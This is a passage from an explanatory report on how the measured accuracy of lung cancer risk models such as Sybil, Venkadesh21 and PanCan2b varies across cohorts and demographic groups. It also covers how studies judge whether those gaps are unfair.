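Removing easy cases from both ends of the risk range has a stronger effect. *Enhancing Cancer Prediction in Challenging Screen-Detected Incident Lung Nodules* (2022) argues that many published AUCs are too high because the test sets include both tiny nodules that no doctor would act on and obvious cancers. Li, Salehjahromi and colleagues (2025), in *Lung Cancer Risk Prediction in Patients with Persistent Pulmonary Nodules*, studied 301 patients at the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston whose nodules had not shrunk for at least three months. They excluded nodules that looked clearly benign, as well as large or fast-growing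 ones that looked clearly malignant. Doctors later diagnosed lung cancer in 62 of the patients. Sybil's one-year AUC was 0.67 and the Brock model's was 0.68, far below their AUCs in most screening studies.

### The range of risk within a group

Excluding both ends of the range lowers the AUC because people with similar risks are hard to put in order. The binormal formula expresses this mathematically. Suppose that the scores, converted to log-odds, follow one bell curve among malignant scans, with mean *μ*₁ and standard deviation *σ*₁, and another among benign scans, with mean *μ*₀ and standard deviation *σ*₀. The difference between a random malignant score and a random benign score then also follows a bell curve. The AUC is the chance that this difference is above zero:

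AUC = Φ( (*μ*₁ − *μ*₀) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₀²) )

Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The AUC rises when the two means move apart and falls when the scores within each kind of scan spread out.

For a well-calibrated model, the formula becomes simpler. Its log-odds equal the true log-odds of cancer, so the ratio of malignant to benign scans at log-odds *x* must be proportional to *e*^*x*. Multiplying a bell curve by *e*^*x* moves its mean up by *σ*² and leaves its width unchanged. The two curves therefore have the same standard deviation *σ*, their means are *σ*² apart, and

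AUC = Φ( *σ* / √2 )

So the AUC of a calibrated model depends only on how widely the risks vary. With *σ* = 1.66 it is 0.88, Sybil's AUC for women, and with *σ* = 1.24 it is 0.81, Sybil's AUC for men. A benign scan one standard deviation above the average would have about 5.3 times the average odds of cancer with the larger *σ* and 3.5 times with the smaller. A perfectly calibrated model could have this gap between women and men because men's risks varied less.

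But the spread of the scores also depends on the model. A model that used only age would give nearly everyone in the NLST a similar score, while a good scan model would give the same people widely varying scores. Men's scores might vary less because their true risks do, or because Sybil gets less information from their scans. The second would be a real weakness in Sybil, but we cannot use the formula to distinguish the two explanations.

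Groups differ in their risk factors. In Feng and colleagues' study of models that select people for screening, 51% of Black participants still smoked, compared with 24% to 33% in the other groups, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Lung cancer screening models show variable performance across populations*. Black participants were also younger on average (59.5 years, against 61 to 63).

A risk factor helps a model rank people only if it varies among them. PanCan2b adds a fixed amount to the score of anyone with emphysema. In a group where everyone has emphysema, every score goes up by the same amount, so the order doesn't change. The model's AUC would probably be lower in that group, even if its weight for emphysema were exactly right.

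### The same models in nine cohorts

Li compared eight models in nine cohorts of 115 to 898 patients each. The models included the Brock formula, Sybil, networks that compare scans taken at different times, and networks that combine a scan with clinical facts. No model did best in every cohort. The table shows Sybil and the Brock formula in eight of the cohorts, leaving out an NLST cohort almost identical to the one in the first row. The Brock formula needs a radiologist's description of the nodule, which was missing in two cohorts.

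| Cohort | Patients (with cancer) | Sybil | Brock |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLST participants with nodules | 896 (147) | 0.88 | 0.79 |
| Vanderbilt, screening | 882 (24) | 0.78 | – |
| Vanderbilt, three scans within five years | 219 (37) | 0.76 | – |
| Vanderbilt, nodules found by chance | 364 (238) | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Pittsburgh, nodules found by chance | 117 (48) | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Colorado, nodules found by chance | 115 (57) | 0.76 | 0.71 |
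| DECAMP, cancers and benign nodules matched on size | 131 (64) | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Vanderbilt, nodules sent for biopsy | 373 (230) | 0.62 | 0.50 |

Sybil's AUC ranges from 0.61 to 0.89, a spread about four times as large as the largest gap between demographic groups in Gaur and colleagues' test. The two models' AUCs mostly rise and fall together, which suggests that much of the variation comes from differences between the patients. Both have their highest AUC in Pittsburgh and do poorly in DECAMP, a study of early lung cancer in military personnel at 12 centres.

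DECAMP is hard because the researchers matched the cancers with benign nodules of similar size, so neither model could use size, the best single clue. Matching on size at one time doesn't remove differences in growth, and a network that compared several scans did better on DECAMP, with an AUC of 0.82.

In the biopsy cohort, the Brock model was no better than guessing. Doctors biopsy nodules that are large, spiky or otherwise suspicious, and the model bases its score largely on the same features. The benign nodules in this cohort therefore share most of these features with the malignant ones.

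Li's 95% intervals are too narrow. Sybil's interval in DECAMP is 0.597 to 0.616, but with 64 cancers and 67 people without cancer, the formula gives roughly 0.51 to 0.70. The printed intervals probably describe the average of the 1,000 bootstrap samples, which becomes more precise with more bootstrap samples even though the number of patients stays the same. The difference between DECAMP and the NLST or Pittsburgh is still much larger than chance would produce. The difference between the two screening cohorts, with AUCs of 0.88 and 0.78, is less certain because Vanderbilt's had only 24 people with cancer.

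*Deep Learning Models for Predicting Malignancy Risk in CT-Detected Pulmonary Nodules*, a review that pools many studies, found the same difference between settings. Clinical formulas had an average AUC of 0.75 for nodules found in screening and 0.60 for nodules found by chance.

This matters for fairness studies because hospitals serve different populations. Suppose Sybil works equally well for two groups within each cohort, but all of the first group's cancers come from a cohort like the NLST's, while half of the second group's come from that cohort and half from one like DECAMP's. If each cancer were compared only with benign scans from its own cohort, Sybil's AUC would be 0.88 for the first group and 0.74 for the second. Similarly, comparing the NLST results with those from the validation of Sybil in a minority population that ILCN describes would mean comparing different hospitals as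 well as different patients.

### Lung disease and scanners

The cause of a gap in AUC between groups can be hard to identify, as the Median Technologies study shows. Bodard and colleagues tested the company's model on 273 people from outside the NLST, 91 of whom had cancer. The AUC was 0.945 overall, 0.969 for the American patients and 0.874 for the European ones.

The European patients came from a French screening study that admitted only people with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a group of lung diseases that includes emphysema. GE scanners produced 72% of the European scans and 8% of the American scans. Bodard and colleagues attribute the lower AUC to the COPD and, in part, to the scanners.

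Both explanations are plausible, but these data can't separate them. Every European patient had COPD, and there was no record of which Americans did, so nobody can compare the Europeans with Americans who also had COPD. The gap could also be partly chance. If the French patients supplied a quarter of the cancers, matching their share of the original collection, the gap of 0.095 would have a standard error of about 0.05 and a p-value of about 0.07.

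COPD could lower an AUC in several ways. Damaged tissue can hide the edge of a tumour, which lowers the scores of malignant scans. Scars and holes in the lung can look suspicious, which raises the scores of benign scans. People with COPD also have a higher risk of cancer, so risk may vary less within a group where everyone has COPD.

Scanner settings can affect a risk score because they change the image. According to *Vision-language model-based semantic-guided imaging biomarker for lung nodule malignancy prediction*, Sybil's scores change with slice thickness and the kernel, a setting that makes the image sharper or smoother. Slices averaged 2.1 mm in Li's NLST set and 0.8 mm in Vanderbilt's screening programme.

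Mixing scans from two machines can lower a group's AUC, even if the machines' scores differ only by a constant shift. Suppose malignant and benign log-odds each have a standard deviation of 1 and their means are 1.5 apart, which gives an AUC of 0.86. If half of the group's scans come from a second machine that adds 1 to every log-odds, the AUC on each machine is still 0.86. But half of the malignant-benign pairs now compare scans from different machines. Among those pairs, the AUC is 0.96 when the malignant scan has the extra 1 and 0.64 when the benign scan has it. The AUC over all pairs falls to 0.83, compared with 0.86 for a group scanned entirely on one machine.

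Contrast dye explains little of Sybil's poor result in Houston. Many patients there had received dye before their scans, unlike the NLST's participants, but Sybil's AUC was 0.69 for scans without dye and 0.65 for scans with it.

### How long researchers follow people

The length of follow-up determines which cancers count. A short follow-up includes mainly tumours that were already visible, and a longer one adds future cancers, which are harder to rank. *Role of sex in lung cancer risk prediction* reports that Sybil's one-year AUC was 0.89 for both women and men among screening participants in one health system, but its six-year AUC was 0.87 for women and 0.79 for men. Whether Sybil seems to work less well for men therefore depends on the length of follow-up. If researchers followed one group for less time than another, perhaps because its members joined the programme later, a larger share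 of its cancers would be already visible and its AUC would look better.

Studies can classify the same scan differently. Yee's *Open-source DL model does well for identifying lung cancer risk* gives an example from the Korean study, a 54-year-old man who smoked heavily and had a hazy nodule 1.5 cm across. Sybil gave him a one-year risk of 13.1%. Two years later the nodule had grown to 2 cm, and doctors diagnosed an adenocarcinoma. For the one-year score, Sybil's developers would count the first scan as benign and Gaur and colleagues would count it as malignant, so its high score would lower one AUC and raise the other.

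Researchers also have to decide how to handle people who don't return for follow-up. Lee and colleagues included only people with a follow-up scan, and Li excluded NLST participants without a confirmed outcome. This is reasonable, because nobody knows whether the excluded people developed cancer. But people with a clear scan have less reason to return than people with a nodule, so the exclusion removes easy benign cases.

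The effect differs between groups if their members return at different rates. Suppose the model has an AUC of 0.99 against clear scans and 0.84 against benign nodules, and half of the benign scans in each of two groups are clear. In the first group, 90% of people return whatever their scan showed, and the AUC stays at 0.915. In the second group, 80% of people with nodules return, but only 40% of people with clear scans do. Two thirds of the remaining benign scans then show nodules, and the AUC falls to 0.89.

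### Ways to adjust for the mix

Matching is the simplest remedy. For each malignant scan from the smaller group, a researcher picks one or more malignant scans from the larger group with a nodule of similar size and type, then does the same for benign scans. The NLST has plenty of White participants to choose from. But matching doesn't add cancers to the smaller group, so a comparison with Black participants would still depend on 28 malignant scans.

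Matching one group's cancers with another's removes a difference in mix, while matching cancers with benign nodules, as in DECAMP, tests how well a model distinguishes them by features other than the matched one. RSNA's *Deep Learning Model Estimates Cancer Risk of Lung Nodules* (2025) describes a study that also used benign nodules of matched size, to compare a deep learning model with the PanCan formula. This is a useful test, but its AUC is a poor guide to performance in ordinary screening.

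Reweighting keeps all the scans but counts some more than others, so that both groups have the same mix. In the Korean example, a researcher could weight the cancers so that visible ones made up 65% of the total weight in each group. Both AUCs would then be 0.77, instead of 0.82 and 0.73.

Weighting makes the estimate less precise. Suppose that 22 of a group's 28 malignant scans showed visible cancers and 6 were taken before the cancer was visible. Weighting them to an even mix would make each of the 6 count almost four times as much as each of the 22, and the estimate would be about as precise as one from 19 equally weighted scans. If a group had no scans taken before a cancer was visible, weighting could not produce an even mix.

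The covariate-adjusted AUC adjusts for differences among the benign scans by comparing each malignant scan only with benign scans that share some characteristic, such as scanner or emphysema status, and then averaging over the malignant scans. In the two-scanner example, this would return the AUC to 0.86 because it excludes pairs from different scanners. Benign scans are plentiful, so the restriction usually reduces precision only slightly.

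This adjustment ignores whatever the characteristic itself contributes to the model's ranking, so adjusting PanCan2b's AUC for age would ignore the ranking that its age term provides. It also doesn't correct for differences in the mix of cancers. If one group has more small-cell cancers, its adjusted AUC may still be lower, so a researcher would have to reweight the cancers as well.

All three methods work only for recorded characteristics, as does Gaur and colleagues' simpler approach of splitting the scans by one clinical factor at a time. Adjustment can also remove too much of an AUC gap. If one group has more advanced lung disease because its members had worse medical care, adjusting for the disease shrinks the gap without making the model more useful to them.

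The case-mix-corrected concordance statistic takes a different approach. It uses the scores to calculate the AUC that a model should have in a given group if every score were exactly right. For two people with scores *p*ᵢ and *p*ⱼ, the chance that the first has cancer and the second doesn't is *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ). The expected AUC is the sum of these chances over pairs in which the first person has the higher score, divided by their sum over all pairs:

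expected AUC = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ) for *p*ᵢ > *p*ⱼ / Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ⱼ) for all *i* ≠ *j*

For the seven people in the earlier example, the expected AUC is 3.34/4.27 = 0.78, close to the 0.8 that the model achieved. If the two highest scores had been 0.12 and 0.11 instead of 0.30 and 0.20, the expected AUC would be 0.67, because the seven risks would be more alike.

A researcher could calculate the expected AUC from Sybil's scores for women and men separately. If it were about 0.81 for men, the range of their scores would explain the gap. If it were 0.87, Sybil would be ranking men less accurately than expected from their scores.

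The statistic relies on the scores being calibrated. If a model squeezed all men's scores too close together, its expected AUC for men would be low, and the correction would hide this fault instead of revealing it. Recalibrating the scores within each group first would reduce this problem, but requires estimating a separate calibration slope for each group. For Black participants in the NLST, that slope would again depend on 28 malignant scans.

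## Testing whether clinical factors explain a gap, and when it is called unfair

To look for explanations, Gaur and colleagues began with the risk factors recorded in the NLST: features of the nodule and the scan, smoking, hazardous work, and earlier illnesses. For each gap, they calculated how common each factor was in the two groups and kept the ten that differed most.

They then split the test set in two by each factor, for example into scans from people with and without high blood pressure, and compared the groups again within each subset. If the gap persisted in either subset, they ruled the factor out. If it shrank and lost significance in both, they considered the factor a possible explanation. They used the same significance tests as for the full test set.

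### Sybil's gap between women and men

The men in the test set had smoked more than the women (a median of 55 pack-years against 46) and were more likely to have done hazardous work without a mask (34% against 13%). The table shows Sybil's AUC in four of the ten splits.

| Scans from people who | Men | Women | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| weighed over 180 pounds | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| weighed 180 pounds or less | 0.77 | 0.88 | < 0.001 |
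| had done hazardous work without a mask | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| had not | 0.82 | 0.89 | < 0.001 |
| had had pneumonia | 0.68 | 0.86 | < 0.001 |
| had not | 0.84 | 0.90 | < 0.01 |
| were over 68 inches tall | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| were 68 inches or shorter | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.17 |

Nine of the ten factors, including smoking, failed to explain the gap because it stayed significant in at least one half. Among people with more than 55 pack-years, the gap was 0.10, larger than in the whole test set.

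The gap seems to disappear among people who had worked without a mask, but that subgroup included only 30 malignant scans from women. An interaction test checks whether a gap differs between two subgroups by more than chance would explain. It divides the difference between the two gaps by the standard error of that difference.

For the mask split, the gaps are 0.00 and 0.07 and the standard error of their difference is about 0.06, so p is about 0.2. For pneumonia, the gaps are 0.18 and 0.06 and p is about 0.03. Sybil may do especially badly on men who have had pneumonia, but with ten splits, one result of this size could easily be chance.

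Height was the exception, as the gap fell to 0.04 both among people over 68 inches tall and among shorter people. About 76% of the men's scans came from the taller group, compared with 6% of the women's, and taller people had an AUC 0.04 lower than shorter people of the same sex. These figures roughly add up to the original gap, since 0.04 remains between men and women of similar height and about 0.03 (0.7 × 0.04) comes from the difference in height.

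Height could explain more or less of the gap than the split suggests. It could explain more because men were seven inches taller than women at the median, so even among people of 68 inches or less the men were probably taller, and the split doesn't remove that difference. It could explain less because pooling the two halves gives a gap of 0.04 with an interval from about −0.02 to 0.10, which includes both zero and the original 0.07. The gap lost significance partly because each half has less data, and tall women supplied only ten malignant scans.

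A difference between the sexes appears to remain at the cut-off for 90% sensitivity, where Sybil raised false alarms on 51% of benign scans from shorter men and 43% of those from shorter women. The confidence intervals did not overlap.

### Venkadesh21 and high blood pressure

Venkadesh21's sensitivity remained lower for Black participants than for White participants in all ten splits. The most striking split was by high blood pressure. People whom doctors had diagnosed with it accounted for 54% of the scans from Black participants and 33% of those from White participants. The table gives the figures for White participants first.

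| | Malignant scans (White / Black) | AUC | Sensitivity at the 90% specificity cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 196 / 16 | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.65 / 0.19 |
| No high blood pressure | 329 / 12 | 0.90 / 0.93 | 0.71 / 0.67 |

Among Black participants, the model flagged 3 of the 16 malignant scans from people with high blood pressure and 8 of the 12 from people without it. Nearly the whole gap is among people with high blood pressure.

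Gaur and colleagues concluded that blood pressure did not explain the gap, because the gap persisted in one half. A joint model, which estimates the effects of race and blood pressure together, supports them. The Mantel–Haenszel method is a simple version that pools the two halves into one odds ratio:

adjusted odds ratio = Σ(*a*ᵢ*d*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ) / Σ(*b*ᵢ*c*ᵢ/*n*ᵢ)

Ignoring blood pressure, the odds that the model flagged a malignant scan were about 3.4 times as high for White as for Black participants. The adjusted odds ratio accounts for blood pressure by counting scans separately for participants with and without high blood pressure. In each group, *a* and *b* are the White participants' flagged and missed malignant scans, *c* and *d* are the Black participants', and *n* is the total. The adjusted ratio is the sum of *ad*/*n* over the two groups divided by the sum of *bc*/*n*, which is (127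 × 13/212 + 234 × 4/341) / (69 × 3/212 + 95 × 8/341), or about 3.3. The higher rate of high blood pressure among Black participants therefore explains almost none of the gap.

Blood pressure might still change the size of the gap, which is different from explaining it. The sensitivity gap is 0.46 among people with high blood pressure and 0.04 among the rest. Interaction tests give p-values of about 0.015 for sensitivity and 0.07 for the AUC. Neither would be significant after correcting for ten splits, and the 16 scans could come from as few as six people. Venkadesh21 analyses only a small cube around the nodule, so it is hard to see why blood pressure would matter. It may be a proxy for something else, or the pattern may be due to chance.

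A joint model could in principle also include smoking, age and nodule size. But with 28 malignant scans from Black participants, it could adjust for perhaps one or two factors before its estimates became too unreliable to use. Gaur and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their study.

### BMI, emphysema and education

People with a BMI under 25 had emphysema on 47% of their scans, compared with 32% for people with a higher BMI. Sybil's AUC gap between the two BMI groups was 0.05 overall. When Gaur and colleagues split the scans by emphysema, the gap fell to 0.03 among people with emphysema and 0.04 among those without. Neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, so emphysema may explain the overall gap.

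This is weak evidence, because the gap was only borderline significant before the split (p = 0.05). If the true gap were 0.05 everywhere, splitting the data evenly by an irrelevant factor would make the gap non-significant in both halves about half the time.

The false alarms give a better idea of how much emphysema matters. At the cut-off for 90% sensitivity, Sybil's specificity was 0.46 for lighter people and 0.53 for heavier people. If emphysema had been as rare in lighter people's benign scans as in heavier people's, specificity for lighter people would have been about 0.48. Emphysema therefore accounts for only about a quarter of the gap.

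Among people with emphysema, PanCan2b had an AUC of 0.68 for lighter participants and 0.80 for heavier ones (p < 0.001). Among people without emphysema, the AUCs were 0.78 and 0.81 (p = 0.43). Gaur and colleagues therefore ruled out emphysema as an explanation for the gap. But they also cite a study that found more severe emphysema in lighter people, and PanCan2b records only whether emphysema is present. Differences in severity might explain part of this gap.

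PanCan2b's specificity was 0.45 for people with a high school diploma and 0.36 for people without one, a gap of 0.09. Gaur and colleagues concluded that nodule size and age both explained this gap. Nodule size is a convincing explanation, since the gap fell to 0.04 for nodules over 6 mm and 0.02 for smaller ones. Age is not convincing, because the gap was still 0.07 among people over 61 and 0.10 among younger people. The confidence intervals overlapped only because each age group had fewer scans. Neither factor removed the gaps for Venkadesh21 and Sybil.

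### What the splits can miss

Gaur and colleagues chose their ten factors only by how much the factors differed between the groups, not by whether they affect how well a model ranks scans. As a result, pipe smoking was included in the comparisons by sex, race and BMI. For sex and race, all ten factors describe the person, not the nodule or the cancer, although cancer type can change an AUC a great deal. The team looked separately at nodule size and type for Black and White participants, but had too few scans to reach a conclusion.

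The rule also makes it hard for a factor that explains only part of a gap to pass. If a factor accounted for a third of Sybil's gap by sex and the scans split into two equal groups, the remaining gap would still be significant in at least one group about 60% of the time, and the factor would be ruled out. Gaur and colleagues tried factors one at a time, so two factors that each explained half of a gap could both be ruled out this way.

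In a small group, it is easier to conclude wrongly that a clinical factor explains a gap, because splitting the data leaves so few cancers that almost any factor can seem to remove it. For example, Venkadesh21's AUC for Black participants with diabetes was based on four malignant scans, and its confidence interval ran from 0.32 to 1.00.

The NLST's records also lack income, so Gaur and colleagues used education as a partial substitute. "Unexplained" therefore means only that none of the ten recorded factors removed the gap on its own.

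### The verdicts under JustEFAB

Gaur and colleagues then used JustEFAB (Justice, Equity, Fairness, and Anti-Bias) to judge whether the gaps were unfair. This framework covers a medical AI system from its design to its use in a clinic, and draws on medical and research ethics, feminist philosophy of science and theories of justice. Gaur and colleagues applied only its first stage, which concerns design, development and the ethical decisions that go with them.

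The study measured fairness by separation, which requires equal error rates in every group. A gap in error rates could still count as fair if a clinical factor explained it, unless that factor was unrelated to lung cancer risk or differed between the groups because of selection, such as unequal access to care, rather than biology.

| Gap | Factor that seemed to explain it | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
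| Sybil, lower accuracy for men | Height | Unfair |
| Venkadesh21, lower sensitivity for Black participants | None | Unfair |
| More false alarms at a BMI under 25 | Emphysema, for Sybil only | Less ethically significant |
| Venkadesh21 and Sybil, more false alarms without a high school diploma | None | Unfair |
| PanCan2b, more false alarms without a high school diploma | Nodule size and age | Fair |

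Whether the gap between the sexes is called unfair depends on how Gaur and colleagues treated height. They did not accept it as an explanation because studies have found no strong link between height and lung cancer risk. But a factor can affect an AUC without affecting cancer risk, as the scanner used does. If Sybil ranks tall people's scans less accurately, height explains part of the gap even if it has no link to cancer risk.

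If height explained the gap between men and women, the gap would still be unfair. A tall man whose cancer Sybil misses has no clinical reason to accept a worse result than a short woman. But tall women would be harmed too, and a fix aimed at men would miss them. It would be better to conclude that Sybil's errors are unfair to some group, and that these data can't yet show how much that group is defined by sex and how much by height.

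For race, Gaur and colleagues report that no recorded factor explained the gap, and that Black participants supplied only 3% of the data. They link this to the NLST's entry rule, which required 30 pack-years of smoking. Studies they cite found that the median Black American with lung cancer had smoked less than that, so the rule excluded most of the Black patients whose cancers the model needed to learn from.

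A critic could object that the procedure treats unfairness as the default. With 28 malignant scans, a real explanation is unlikely to show up, so the smaller the group, the more likely its gap is to be called "unexplained" and therefore unfair. Gaur and colleagues could answer that the opposite default is worse, because a group with little data would then never have enough evidence for anyone to act. That is a good reason to collect more scans from Black participants, the remedy Gaur and colleagues also draw from JustEFAB, but a weaker reason to call the gap a proven bias.

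They were more lenient on BMI because lighter people have more lung cancer and more emphysema, and because the models missed no more cancers among them. In *Racial difference in BMI and lung cancer diagnosis*, Zhao, Barta and colleagues (2022) confirm that lighter participants in the NLST had more lung cancer. Doctors diagnosed it in 4.9% of participants with a BMI under 25, 3.8% of those from 25 to 30 and 2.8% of those at 30 or above. After adjustment for smoking, age and other factors, White participants with a BMI of 30 or above had 0.64 times the odds of lung cancer of White participants under 25.

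Zhao and colleagues' data don't establish their claim that this relationship was absent among Black participants. The odds ratio for that group was 0.72, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.25, which easily includes 0.64. The study had about 100 cancers among Black participants, too few to detect a modest difference between the races.

Lighter people's higher risk can justify the extra false alarms that Sybil and Venkadesh21 raised among them. It can't justify PanCan2b's much lower AUC for this group, which the verdict covers too. Gaur and colleagues are also inconsistent, because their conclusion lists the BMI gap as one of four gaps that would lead to unfair outcomes.

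JustEFAB is one of several frameworks. *What makes clinical machine learning fair?* sets out another, a proportionate approach in which what fairness requires depends on what is ethically justifiable and technically possible. A developer might therefore have to reduce Sybil's gap between men and women, which can be measured using the hundreds of cancers in the NLST, before a gap that no available data could measure.

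### Can unequal performance be fair?

Gaur and colleagues treat a gap as a problem unless something explains it. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) disagree with this starting point in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*. Even the best possible model, one that returns the exact probability of disease given its inputs, will usually perform differently across groups because the groups have different mixes of risk. Whether a model performs equally across groups is therefore an unreliable sign of whether it is fair.

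They show this with causal graphs, which are diagrams of how variables affect each other. Two of their cases apply when a disease causes what appears in the data, as a tumour causes what appears in a scan. In label shift, the disease is more common in one group but looks the same in both. In presentation shift, the disease is equally common in both groups but looks different between them.

Under label shift, groups differ in cancer rate, but malignant nodules look alike across groups, and so do benign ones. Any model that doesn't use group membership, good or bad, will then have the same sensitivity and specificity in each group, because it gives the same scores to scans that look the same. Venkadesh21 does not use race, so if malignant nodules looked alike in Black and White participants, its sensitivity would differ only by chance, however much their cancer rates differed. If the gap is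 real, then the malignant nodules in the two groups must look different on the scans, perhaps because of their size, type or the scanner settings. The same reasoning applies to Sybil, because men and women in the test set had almost the same cancer rate.

Pfohl and colleagues recommend a weighted comparison in place of a raw one. The researcher picks a control variable *V*, such as emphysema, and reweights the whole population so that *V* is distributed as it is in the group of interest. The remaining difference is

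*T* = (performance in the group) − (performance in the reweighted population)

If *T* is near zero, the distribution of *V* accounts for the gap. For example, with White participants as the comparison population, giving them the Black participants' blood pressure mix lowers Venkadesh21's sensitivity for them only from 0.69 to 0.68, so *T* is about −0.28 and the gap of 0.30 barely changes. Giving Black participants the White participants' mix instead raises their sensitivity from 0.39 to 0.49, which appears to explain a third of the gap. When the gap differs this much between the two blood pressure groups, how much of it appears explained depends on whose mix the researcher uses.

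A poor model can pass this test. If a network did badly on lungs with emphysema because its developers trained it on too few of them, controlling for emphysema would make a BMI gap disappear, even though better training could have prevented the gap. Pfohl and colleagues also warn that both raw and weighted comparisons can mislead if the data do not represent the people on whom doctors will use the model, unless the researcher knows how the data were selected. The NLST data may not represent those people.

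Jones, Castro and colleagues (2023) explain in *No Fair Lunch* why data alone can't show whether a gap is unfair. They sort the differences between groups in medical imaging datasets into three kinds: how common the disease is, how it looks, and how doctors label it. Each can be fair or unfair. Breast cancer looks different in men and women because their breast tissue differs in density, and a model should learn that. But if doctors in one region refer patients for ultrasound later than doctors in another, the disease will also look different in the two regions, this time because of unequal care. The two datasets could have the same statistical structure.

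Their rough guide is to imagine a setting without the bias and ask whether the difference would remain. If Sybil does worse on men because of male anatomy, it would. If Venkadesh21 misses cancers in Black participants because less access to care before the trial left them with different lung damage, the difference would disappear. Both explanations are conjectures at present. Jones and colleagues add that when a disease looks different across groups, it may not be equally predictable in all of them, so a performance gap alone is unlikely to be a meaningful measure of bias in the algorithm.

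This weakens the verdicts of Gaur and colleagues but does not reverse them. Splitting the data by risk factors can't show whether men's scans are harder to read or Sybil reads them badly. Venkadesh21 has equal AUCs for the two sexes, which is some evidence that men's nodules, at least, are not harder to read.

### What developers have to report

Rules on reporting performance by group are recent and leave most of these choices to the developer. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, recommends that researchers report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones, and describe any steps they took to make the model fair. It is a publication standard with no legal force.

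The US Food and Drug Administration, which authorises medical devices, published draft guidance on AI-enabled devices in January 2025. It recommends that manufacturers submit results for subgroups such as sex, age, race and ethnicity. The European Union's AI Act goes further by legally requiring developers of high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, to examine their data for possible biases and, where appropriate, state how the system performs for particular groups. For medical devices, these duties begin in August 2027 at the earliest.

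The Act also lets developers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. This matters for lung screening because researchers can calculate AUC by race only if a trial recorded race, and Gaur and colleagues point out that other screening trials often hold little demographic information for privacy reasons.

None of these documents sets a largest acceptable gap or a minimum number of cancers per group. A developer could meet the request for subgroup results by reporting an AUC for Black patients based on five malignant scans, though the confidence interval that TRIPOD+AI recommends would show how imprecise that estimate was.

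Many researchers still don't report results by group. In a systematic review of machine learning models that identify diseases from electronic health records, only 5% of studies assessed fairness. Of 73 healthcare AI studies from 2020 to 2024, 90% defined groups by demographic variables and only 14% by clinical ones. Gaur and colleagues needed clinical variables such as emphysema and nodule size to interpret the gaps they found.

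## Whether the same gaps appear in other cohorts

A gap caused by the model should reappear when researchers test the same model on other patients, but one caused by chance or by the particular scans in the NLST may not. Researchers have compared Sybil's performance by sex in Boston, and by race and BMI in Chicago. They have also tested Venkadesh21 and the PanCan formula in a large European study, but it provides little information about differences between groups.

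### Sybil in women and men in Boston

Researchers at two Boston hospitals, Massachusetts General and Brigham and Women's, gathered 16,375 lung cancer screening scans taken between January 2015 and June 2021. After exclusions, they had 10,573 scans from 6,127 people, 47.3% of them women. These were ordinary screening patients, so many of the scans probably showed no nodule, whereas every scan in Gaur and colleagues' test showed one. The hospitals' cancer registry linked 341 of the scans to a lung cancer diagnosis within six years, roughly 185 from women and 156 from men.

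| Cancer within | AUC, women (95% interval) | AUC, men (95% interval) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 0.89 (0.85–0.93) | 0.89 (0.85–0.94) | 0.00 |
| 2 years | 0.85 (0.80–0.90) | 0.82 (0.77–0.88) | 0.03 |
| 3 years | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 0.81 (0.76–0.87) | 0.02 |
| 4 years | 0.83 (0.78–0.88) | 0.80 (0.75–0.86) | 0.03 |
| 5 years | 0.84 (0.79–0.89) | 0.78 (0.73–0.84) | 0.06 |
| 6 years | 0.88 (0.83–0.93) | 0.79 (0.72–0.86) | 0.09 |

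Sybil did worse for men in every year after the first. Each row includes the cancers from the rows above it, so these gaps are weaker evidence than independent results would be. Only the six-year gap was statistically significant before correction (p = 0.009), and it narrowly missed the Bonferroni threshold for six tests.

The p-value is probably too small as well. The Boston team calculated confidence intervals by resampling people rather than scans, which is the right approach with 1.7 scans per person. But their p-value came from DeLong's test, which in its ordinary form treats scans as independent. The intervals imply a standard error of about 0.044 for the six-year gap, which gives a p-value of about 0.04.

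The six-year figures also have the weakest follow-up. The study came out in 2023, so only scans from the first two years or so could have had six years of follow-up. People counted as cancer-free if they had at least one later screening scan that radiologists placed in Lung-RADS category 1 or 2, the two least suspicious. One such scan can show that a person had no cancer after a year, but not after six. The team excluded 27.6% of the original participants for lack of follow-up. Women made up 47.0% of those excluded, almost the same as their share of those who stayed, so the exclusions did not obviously favour either sex.

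#### What Boston adds to the NLST result

For the one-year score, the gap is 0.07 in the NLST (interval 0.03 to 0.11) and zero in Boston (−0.06 to 0.06). Chance could account for the difference. A true gap of 0.03 to 0.06 would fit both intervals, and a test of whether the two gaps differ gives a p-value of about 0.06, or a little more after allowing for repeated scans in the NLST.

The labels also differ, which may matter more. Gaur and colleagues' malignant scans include some taken years before diagnosis, so they are most comparable to the bottom of the Boston table, where the gap is 0.06 to 0.09, not the top. Sybil's developers, who used one-year labels on NLST scans, found no sex difference in the one-year AUC either. All three results are consistent with Sybil finding existing cancers about equally well in both sexes but predicting later ones less well in men.

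That explanation works only if the gap is large among cancers diagnosed more than a year after the scan. The earlier comparison of Sybil's AUCs suggested that about 65% of the malignant scans in the NLST test came from the year before diagnosis. If so, and if there was no gap among those scans, the gap among the other 35% would have to be 0.20 to produce 0.07 overall, which is large but possible. In Boston, if half of the six-year cancers were diagnosed after the first year, the gap among those would have to be about 0.18, again assuming no gap in the first year. The NLST records include diagnosis dates, so anyone with access to the data could calculate Sybil's AUC by sex separately for scans taken within a year of diagnosis and for earlier ones.

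The Boston team suggested that lung cancer grows more slowly in women, so a tumour diagnosed in the sixth year would more often have been present, if tiny, on the first scan. They cite an earlier study in which lung cancer was nearly twice as common in women as in men of similar age and smoking history. In their own data, 3.7% of women's scans led to a diagnosis, compared with 2.8% of men's. If they are right, the gap comes from the mix of cancers, not from any difficulty with men's scans. They reasonably call the idea hypothesis-generating.

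They also concluded that Sybil does not need retraining, but the evidence is too weak to support this. The 90% interval for the one-year gap runs from about −0.05 to 0.05, which only just meets the margin used earlier to show that Venkadesh21 ranks women and men about equally well. The six-year result does not support equal performance.

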